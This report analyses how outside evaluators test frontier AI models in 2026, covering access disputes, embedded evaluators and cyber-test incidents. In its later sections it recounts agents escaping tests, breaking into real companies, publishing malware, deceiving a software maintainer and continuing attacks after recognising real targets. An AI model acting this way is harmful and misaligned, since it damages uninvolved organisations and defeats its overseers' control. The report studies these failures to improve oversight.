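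To cope with shortages of time, computing power, access and experts, France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first ask who will use a result, what decision it will inform, and what result would change that decision. It then recommends starting with light tests, investigating further if these show signs of a problem, and reporting the limits of the work.

Suppose an institute has 100 working days to check a model for five dangers. A thorough test of one danger takes 40 days, so it has time to test for only two. If a light test takes eight days, the institute can instead screen for all five dangers in 40 days, test the most worrying one thoroughly, and have 20 days left.

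A light test may miss a danger altogether. UK AISI's finding about computing limits suggests this is more likely for agents, because a model that fails with little computing power may succeed when it has longer to work. To reduce this risk, an institute could pick one danger at random for a thorough test even when the light test finds nothing. Institutes could also divide the thorough tests between them, though each would then depend on the others' access to the model.

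A single member produced each of the Canadian and French papers. All ten members completed the best-practice document together, but it is guidance for evaluators and does not give any institute a right to another's test questions or findings.

### The White House asks to test first

In September 2026, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the US had access to it. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

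A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before America's partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The reason is plausible, since a model good at finding software flaws might find them in American networks. But the policy fits badly with the institutes' 2024 promise to share access, and it lets one partner decide when the other may begin testing.

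If the institutes test in turn, a developer plans to release a model in four weeks, and the American tests take three, the British institute has one week to find a problem and persuade the developer to fix it. Testing in turn would still allow an independent check if the developer keeps the same version available and leaves the second institute enough time.

In his letter to the committee, sent before Politico's report, de Zoete said that UK AISI still had access to some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested GPT-6 Astra before it was released. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence of the institute's role, since an institute with limited staff doesn't have to test every model, but UK AISI did not make the decision to leave out Mythos 5.1.

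In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access to a Google model does not show that the dispute was over, because the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not name all the models being tested. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

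Formally, the White House had only made a request. But Business Standard notes that the US government had already used its legal powers that year to stop Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic had good reason to expect that a refusal could lead to an order. The developer has the most direct control over a joint test because it holds the model, and the government that can restrict the developer's exports has control through that power. UK AISI neither holds the model nor has the power to restrict its export.

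UK AISI has expertise that developers want. On 12 October it published its view of which technical practices frontier AI companies most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. The companies can ignore this advice, but they have a reason to keep sending the institute models if it continues to find faults they have missed. They also need to trust its security, which it had to improve after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

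### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI got its new name after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he thought AI had a branding problem.

The centre's duties changed little when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to assess foreign systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in those of adversaries. It develops and runs evaluations with other federal agencies. The listed duties do not include testing with allied institutes, and the centre's main international task is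 to resist foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* shows that the centre already had this task in 2025.

The bigger change is in who manages the centre. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, to co-manage it, according to CNA. Cairncross's office later asked the companies to withhold models from Britain. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

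Cairncross therefore has influence over the American tests and when British testers can start theirs. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and an ally that relies on the centre's results would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened them. The centre's work may also overlap with that of the standards body OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

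A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would help the centre hire testers and buy computing time, but it would not by itself oblige developers to supply their models.

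### Australia proposes a regulator

Australia wants to make such access compulsory. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety and security rules for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. The same day, it published the recommendations of its review of an earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

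1. keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluation of the models;
4. report incidents to the government rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. This split would let the institute's scientists concentrate on whether a finding is correct and leave punishment to the regulator. The regulator would not need to hire its own testers, who are scarce. Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, it could also penalise a company for refusing an evaluation.

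The same division could make companies less open with the institute. An engineer who now shows a tester a weak safeguard to get help might hesitate if the tester could pass the information to a regulator. A parliamentary committee had recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict the government's use of volunteered information against the company that provided it. The November announcement did not mention them for the new rules, although the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections for incident reports.

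The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier AI company. It has also not settled what an independent evaluation would involve, including how to give evaluators meaningful access while protecting companies' models and commercial secrets. The law could, for instance, let the company choose its evaluator, or allow tests only after release.

Australia's main leverage is access to its market. A company that earns little there might prefer to leave or delay a launch, particularly if the US government had asked it not to share the model abroad. If other countries adopted the same requirement, the company would lose more revenue by refusing, and the countries' institutes could agree to accept one thorough evaluation instead of each demanding its own. Australia already has a partner for such work, since its institute agreed with UK AISI in May 2026 to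 collaborate on evaluation practices and share research findings.

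## Developers testing one another and admitting outside evaluators

Until a law like Australia's takes effect, developers mostly decide who may test their models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let each other test their models. Both have also relied on outside evaluators, and in the autumn of 2026 they began letting some of these evaluators work inside their companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

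In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

Each company tested the other's public models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use to send queries to a model, so neither had to show the other an unreleased model. For the other's tests, each company relaxed some of its own API's safety filters, which sit outside the model and would have interfered with the testing.

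| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Who chose the tests | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Main subjects | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Who published the results | Anthropic | OpenAI |

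In Anthropic's most laborious test, a version of Claude that would not refuse harmful requests played the user in thousands of long, invented conversations with the AI models being tested. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without information about which model was being tested.

OpenAI's o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and in most cases a simple request was enough. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues also rate o4-mini as equal to or better than Anthropic's models overall. But their detailed results group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse, so the summary seems too favorable.

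OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

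The exchange gave each company tests it had not written, which were less likely to share its blind spots. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour because they went beyond what it normally tested.

Two rivals that test each other could agree to be lenient, as Argentina and Brazil could in their nuclear inspections. The results are some evidence that the two companies did not, since each reported faults in the other's models and conceded that the other's did better on some tests. However, no outside body checked both companies, as the IAEA does for Argentina and Brazil. The companies also shared their results with each other before publishing them, which Anthropic said was to prevent major misunderstandings.

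Both companies used the public API, but it did not give them equal access. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out tests that relied on a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could print passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. Parties that want equal access therefore have to specify what each will be able to see.

Neither company claimed to have made an exact comparison. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, for example, human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then reused them on others. Claude beat o3 on this test, but attacks designed for OpenAI's models might have missed Claude's weaknesses.

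The exercise also could not help anyone decide whether to release a model, because all six were already public. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. To learn about an unreleased model, rivals would need far more access than the developers gave each other in 2025.

### One evaluator with several rival clients

Developers are more willing to show unreleased models to an outsider, even one that also works for their competitors. In February 2026 the nonprofit METR began a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for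 Anthropic, also works with OpenAI.

An evaluator with several clients has to keep each one's secrets from the others. It can work on the client's premises and leave the material there, or avoid learning some secrets in the first place. Anthropic, for example, withholds some details of its models' architecture even from the METR staff it has admitted to its offices. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). None of these methods can make an evaluator forget what it has learned, but a cooling-off period can make that know-how less useful to the next client, much as the 1948 signals rules made people wait before taking assignments where they might be captured.

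The client's secrets also affect what the evaluator can publish. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they are taking on trust.

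METR also published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR (2026)). Publishing both versions takes little effort, and if a client persuades an evaluator to soften a finding, anyone can see the change and judge whether new evidence justified it.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that this free use and its need for access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with AI company employees (KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Refusing fees removes one kind of pressure, but an evaluator still cannot test unreleased models without the companies' permission.

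### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They set out the terms of the investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

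The plan was for a two-day visit. After METR raised questions and described gaps in the data in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. METR therefore wrote its early drafts from about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually had. It got the rest partly because it could tell OpenAI in writing what was missing, which supports Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to let evaluators report gaps in their evidence.

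METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that each one came from. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator that can't collect the data itself can use a check like this to find out whether its host has left much out.

OpenAI had more control over the scope. METR agreed to answer seven questions, six of which were close to questions it had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help.

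OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not explain its root cause. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged beforehand that a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months.

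METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI supplied further data when asked. Its team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement and state at the top of the report whether it thought important information was missing. It stated that none was, except where the report noted an omission. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

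OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. To its credit, METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even from a helpful client.

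METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and thought the investigation set a strong precedent. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the incident (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Both views can be right, because OpenAI shared data generously on the seven questions but kept METR away from other questions.

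### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so it could become another shared evaluator.

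On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and this pledge commits them to much less than Altman's does. A company could hire one auditor for a short review and plausibly claim to have kept the pledge.

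Anthropic went much further on 15 October, when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's terms there were considerably better than those it had accepted at OpenAI in the summer:

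| Term | At OpenAI, July and August | At Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two from METR and one contractor | Six from METR |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Contact with staff | Interviews on request | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, with a few subjects excluded |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
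| What METR may say about removals | Whether it thinks anything important is missing | Whether it thinks the removals were justified |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. So far METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic lists freedom to publish among the things an evaluator needs, but it doesn't give that freedom to evaluators in the lowest tier.

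OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks are as follows:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.
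- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

OpenAI's outside evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data, but only as far as each assessment requires. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

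OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met that pledge. He is right that it has not met the part about access to staff and messages.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

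The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were partly asking for better terms for their own employers. But the conditions are a useful standard for judging what the developers have done.

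**Independence.** AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Evaluators should control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings, though the Forum does not object to ordinary fees. Accenture seems to fall short because it also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. An evaluator that helps sell a product has a reason to avoid finding it dangerous.

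Developers should embed evaluators from more than one organisation, with different views, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. OpenAI's four assessors bring different kinds of expertise but mostly study different subjects. This divides the work efficiently but ensures little replication, so if METR makes a mistake about monitoring, Transluce's review of alignment tests may not reveal it.

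**Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be allowed to redact material only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. In August, OpenAI had a much broader right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to this condition, since they fix the categories of redaction in advance and let METR criticise how Anthropic uses them.

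A company should not sue evaluators or cut their funding because it dislikes a reasonable method or an unflattering conclusion. This will be hard to guarantee while each company chooses and pays its own evaluators, since it can decline to renew a contract and give another reason. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but thinks that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. If the developers controlled the pool, perhaps through their planned standards body, an evaluator would depend less on any one company but would still depend on the industry.

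Embedded evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and workspaces as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff privately. The Forum allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic also excludes legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. OpenAI is further from this standard, because its assessors cannot read Slack and are limited in whom they can talk to.

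### Access without evidence

The companies' promises are mostly about access, and a Brookings commentary published that month objects in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's work at OpenAI lends the objection some support. The team had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

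The agents reviewing the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made errors and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the reviewing model did not clearly explain that this was deceptive. METR checked what it could by hand but expects other mistakes remain. It would not have had time to read the extra material that more access would have provided.

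Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is harder to repeat than a test on a public model, because a second team cannot easily recreate six months of conversations and observations inside a company. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this by keeping logs and leaving tests that another evaluator could run on the same version of the model.

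Even a careful, repeatable test may reveal little about how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the setting of a test, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested (KPBS). Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can study how a model behaves while employees use it for ordinary work.

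### Dependence on the host

While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's knowledge of biology. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

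Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Evaluators with several clients have a little more power than he suggests, because they can cite one developer's terms when negotiating with another. METR could now ask OpenAI for the publication rights it has at Anthropic. But if METR refused to work without those rights, OpenAI could choose a less demanding evaluator and still keep its pledge under the accord.

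### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported allegations that the misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation helping to analyse OpenAI's models (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*). On 1 October OpenAI said three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

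Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it had not told him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

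The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not say what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. There is too little public evidence to tell which side is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets to an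 evaluator, especially if the evaluator also works for its rivals.

But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to METR even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to say as little as possible. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced in November.

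OpenAI's November rules make the limits clearer by approving certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask it to confirm things they learned informally. An approved employee is now safer than Korbak was, but someone who wants to report a problem to the assessors without the company finding out cannot do so.

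Anthropic, by contrast, lets employees tell METR anything they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, apart from the excluded subjects. The American section at Bletchley Park had similar access. An evaluator with this access can find a problem that nobody in the company thought to show it.

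## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Embedded evaluators mostly study a developer's systems from the inside, but in many cybersecurity tests an outside company builds a practice network for the developer's model to attack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the contractor Irregular for such tests. In 2026, each confirmed that its models had broken into real systems during these tests.

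### One contractor and four developers

In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told in the instructions that they had no internet access. An error in the setup gave them access anyway, and the models generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Irregular had also given one invented company a name that matched a real website's address. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers normally check for such matches but missed this one. In four runs Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models also breached two other organisations, and in one case 15 outside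 systems ran malicious software that Claude had published.

OpenAI (2026) describes a similar attack on a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta's model changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement on 5 August (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google says Gemini entered three companies' systems and stopped each time once it recognised they were real.

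| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One case in January, others from April | No date published | Early July | May |
| Discovery | Anthropic found the first three cases by 24 July | Irregular, by 29 July | Irregular, no date published | Irregular, by the end of July |
| Notice between developer and contractor | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular told Meta in late July | Irregular told Google at the end of July |
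| Notice to victims | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of the three | By 4 August | No date published | By 18 September |
| Public disclosure | 30 July, and September for the January case | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |

### How the warning travelled

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the intrusion METR later investigated. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to that breach, but OpenAI treats the breach as separate from Irregular's tests. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found the three breaches there.

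Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). So Anthropic's warning probably reached the other clients through Irregular. Irregular says it reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the problem, which supports this order of events.

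The companies have not published these notices. Irregular may have passed on Anthropic's warning, or may have told each client only about that client's own models. OpenAI had learned by 4 August that other developers had related incidents. None of the published statements shows whether Irregular also warned clients whose models had stayed inside the simulation.

It took about six months for anyone to notice the problem, but the warning then spread quickly. EconoTimes reports that in September Anthropic added a fourth breach, from January, and attributed it to the same contractor and the same kind of error. If Anthropic or Irregular had caught the error in January, Irregular could have fixed it before Google's test in May and Meta's in July.

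Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, four days before it told Irregular. During those days Irregular could still have been testing other clients' models in an environment with the same fault, though neither company has said whether it was. A client that suspects a fault in a shared environment should therefore tell the evaluator the same day, even before confirming the details.

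### UK AISI's live-internet runs

UK AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with attacks.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

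The agents began acting outside the limits on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. It told GitHub, where the agents had been active, before publishing its account, which was public by 4 August.

UK AISI found its problem in three days, while the fault in Irregular's tests lasted for months, probably partly because the institute had full operational control. The people who saw the alarm worked for the organisation that ran the test, so they did not have to ask a client or contractor how the test was supposed to be set up.

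But full control also meant that nobody else had to approve internet access. UK AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute ran the agents without any network restrictions. His criticism is fair, especially since UK AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

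The institute also failed to tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. A developer's staff might have caught either mistake if they had reviewed the test plan.

### Who configures and watches the test

Anthropic wrote instructions saying there was no internet access, but Irregular supplied machines that had it. Each company relied on a description of the environment that nobody had checked against the real one. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the runs more carefully.

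Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). His company usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. Developers presumably have some influence over those deadlines, so they may share responsibility for the pressure. Lahav also said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, which suggests checking the setup in advance would have taken little time.

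A sensible rule would make the evaluator responsible for the environment and have the developer check it before every run. For a test that is supposed to be offline, the developer's staff could try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the simulation. If they succeeded, the run would not start. The nuclear inspectorates' quality checks work in much the same way.

Breaches of real systems are hard to spot by watching the runs. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it searched, so reading 1,000 random transcripts would have given only about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular adds that the breaches usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. The transcripts were also full of attacks on the simulated network, which the models were supposed to attack.

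An alarm on the network connection would be simpler. In an offline test, any outside connection is a fault, so the alarm needs no way to tell whether an attack is part of the exercise. If a test needs the internet, the evaluator can allow only a short list of addresses and route all traffic through a monitored gateway. Three American agencies, including NIST, recommended such limits in October, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). These limits make a test less realistic, and Lahav and UK AISI argue that some tests of hacking ability need internet access.

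### Who may stop a run

When a developer supplies the model and a contractor supplies the network, either can usually end a test, the developer by cutting off the model or the contractor by shutting down the machines. Their contract should let each do so without waiting for the other, because an unnecessary halt delays the test by a few hours or days, while a breach harms an outsider who never agreed to take part.

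A developer could also use this right to avoid an embarrassing result, by claiming a safety concern and stopping the test when its model is about to fail. The contract should require whoever stops a run to give a written reason, and let the evaluator report the halt along with its findings. Both parties should have to approve a restart, because each can check something the other can't.

The October guidance recommends that an organisation resume a test only when its senior leadership accepts the risk. Before restarting, staff should confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). When two organisations are involved, they also have to specify in their contract whose leadership decides.

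Models do not reliably stop themselves when a test reaches a real system. Google says that Gemini stopped, and an unreleased Claude model stopped after concluding that its target was real. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued the attack.

### Who must tell whom

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients be able to learn later whether their tests used a faulty setup. For this to work, the evaluator has to record the environment version and settings it used in every run. When it finds a fault, it can then identify the affected clients from its records instead of waiting for each client to search its own transcripts.

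The evaluator's duty of confidentiality to one client should not prevent it from warning its other clients. It can tell them which environment was faulty, what the fault was and when it was present, without naming the client that found it or describing that client's model. The contracts could require this warning within a day and allow more time for the transcripts and other evidence.

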